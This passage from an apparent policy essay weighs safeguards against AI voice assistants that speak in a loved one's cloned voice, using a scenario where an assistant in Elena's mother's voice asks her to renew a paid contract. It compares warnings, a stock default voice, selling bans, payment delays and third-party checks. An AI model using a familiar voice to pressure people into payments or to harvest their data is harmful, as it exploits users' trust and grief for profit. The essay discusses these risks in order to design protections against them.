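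A better warning would be about the request. Just before asking Elena for money, the assistant could switch to a stock voice and tell her that the company wrote the next message and will profit if she agrees, and that her mother had no part in it. She may not have thought of all that, and it bears directly on her decision. This warning also goes further than the bare disclosure Zamir criticised in the trust game. Nobody has tested such a warning with a loved voice, and some listeners might trust the company more for being candid, which would undo part of the benefit.

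### Safeguards that don't rely on a warning

Other safeguards change what the voice may do or give the listener time. The table compares five that companies could adopt now.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock voice by default | A company giving users a familiar voice they never asked for | Anything a voice does after the user has chosen it |
| No selling or urgent requests in a loved voice | Pleas like the one to Elena | Small talk that collects information for advertisers |
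| Easy switching to another voice | Being stuck with a voice that has become upsetting or pushy | Pleas to listeners who can't bear to switch |
| A pause before payment | Decisions made in a moment of guilt or panic | Guilt that is still there the next day |
| An independent check on requests for money | Scams, and large payments by confused users | Many small payments, or a dishonest checker |

A neutral default has almost no downside, because users can still choose a familiar voice. The default doesn't have to sound flat. A company could reasonably pick the voice that users find clearest, as long as it doesn't base the choice on sales.

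The ban on selling protects people who can't resist, since it doesn't depend on what they notice or how they feel. But it must define selling carefully. "Buy this jersey" is plainly selling. "Who's your favourite player, love?" may be too, if the answer goes to an advertiser, so the ban should cover questions asked for commercial reasons. To enforce that, regulators would have to see the company's instructions to the software, because commercial questions sound like ordinary ones.

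Forbidding urgent requests in a loved voice would probably make fire alarms only slightly less effective, since a stranger's voice worked about as well as a mother's in the smoke alarm trials. An exception for alarms that a family sets up itself would do no harm, but an assistant that can declare its own emergencies in a daughter's voice would be using the scammers' most effective tactic.

Letting users switch voices easily respects their choice, and the Chinese rule on leaving a conversation shows that lawmakers can write such a requirement. But Elena would have to turn off her mother's voice to think clearly about the bill.

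A pause deals with that better. If Elena can't renew the contract until the next day, whatever she says to her mother's voice, and the company then asks her to confirm in writing, the plea has some time to wear off. EU consumers already have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, although a renewal may not start a new period. A pause protects Elena more than a right to withdraw because she doesn't have to act to keep her money. It would be a nuisance for small purchases, so companies might apply it only to renewals and to amounts above a limit the user sets. It also fails in a real emergency, when a relative may need money within the hour.

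In those cases, someone has to check the request through another channel, for example by ringing the relative on a known number or asking for the family codeword. Assistants could refuse to send money when a voice is the only proof of identity. The Chinese rules go further by requiring a company to step in and contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if it finds that the user is suffering or about to suffer a major financial loss.

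Having someone else check on a confused man could stop him from giving his savings to a caller who sounds like his grandson, but the company would have to watch what he says about money and report it to the checker. If the checker is his son, the man may not want him to know what he spends, and the son may be the one taking advantage of him. Letting users choose their own checker while they are well, and change their choice later, would reduce this danger. So would having the bank do the checking, since it doesn't benefit if he keeps talking to the voice.
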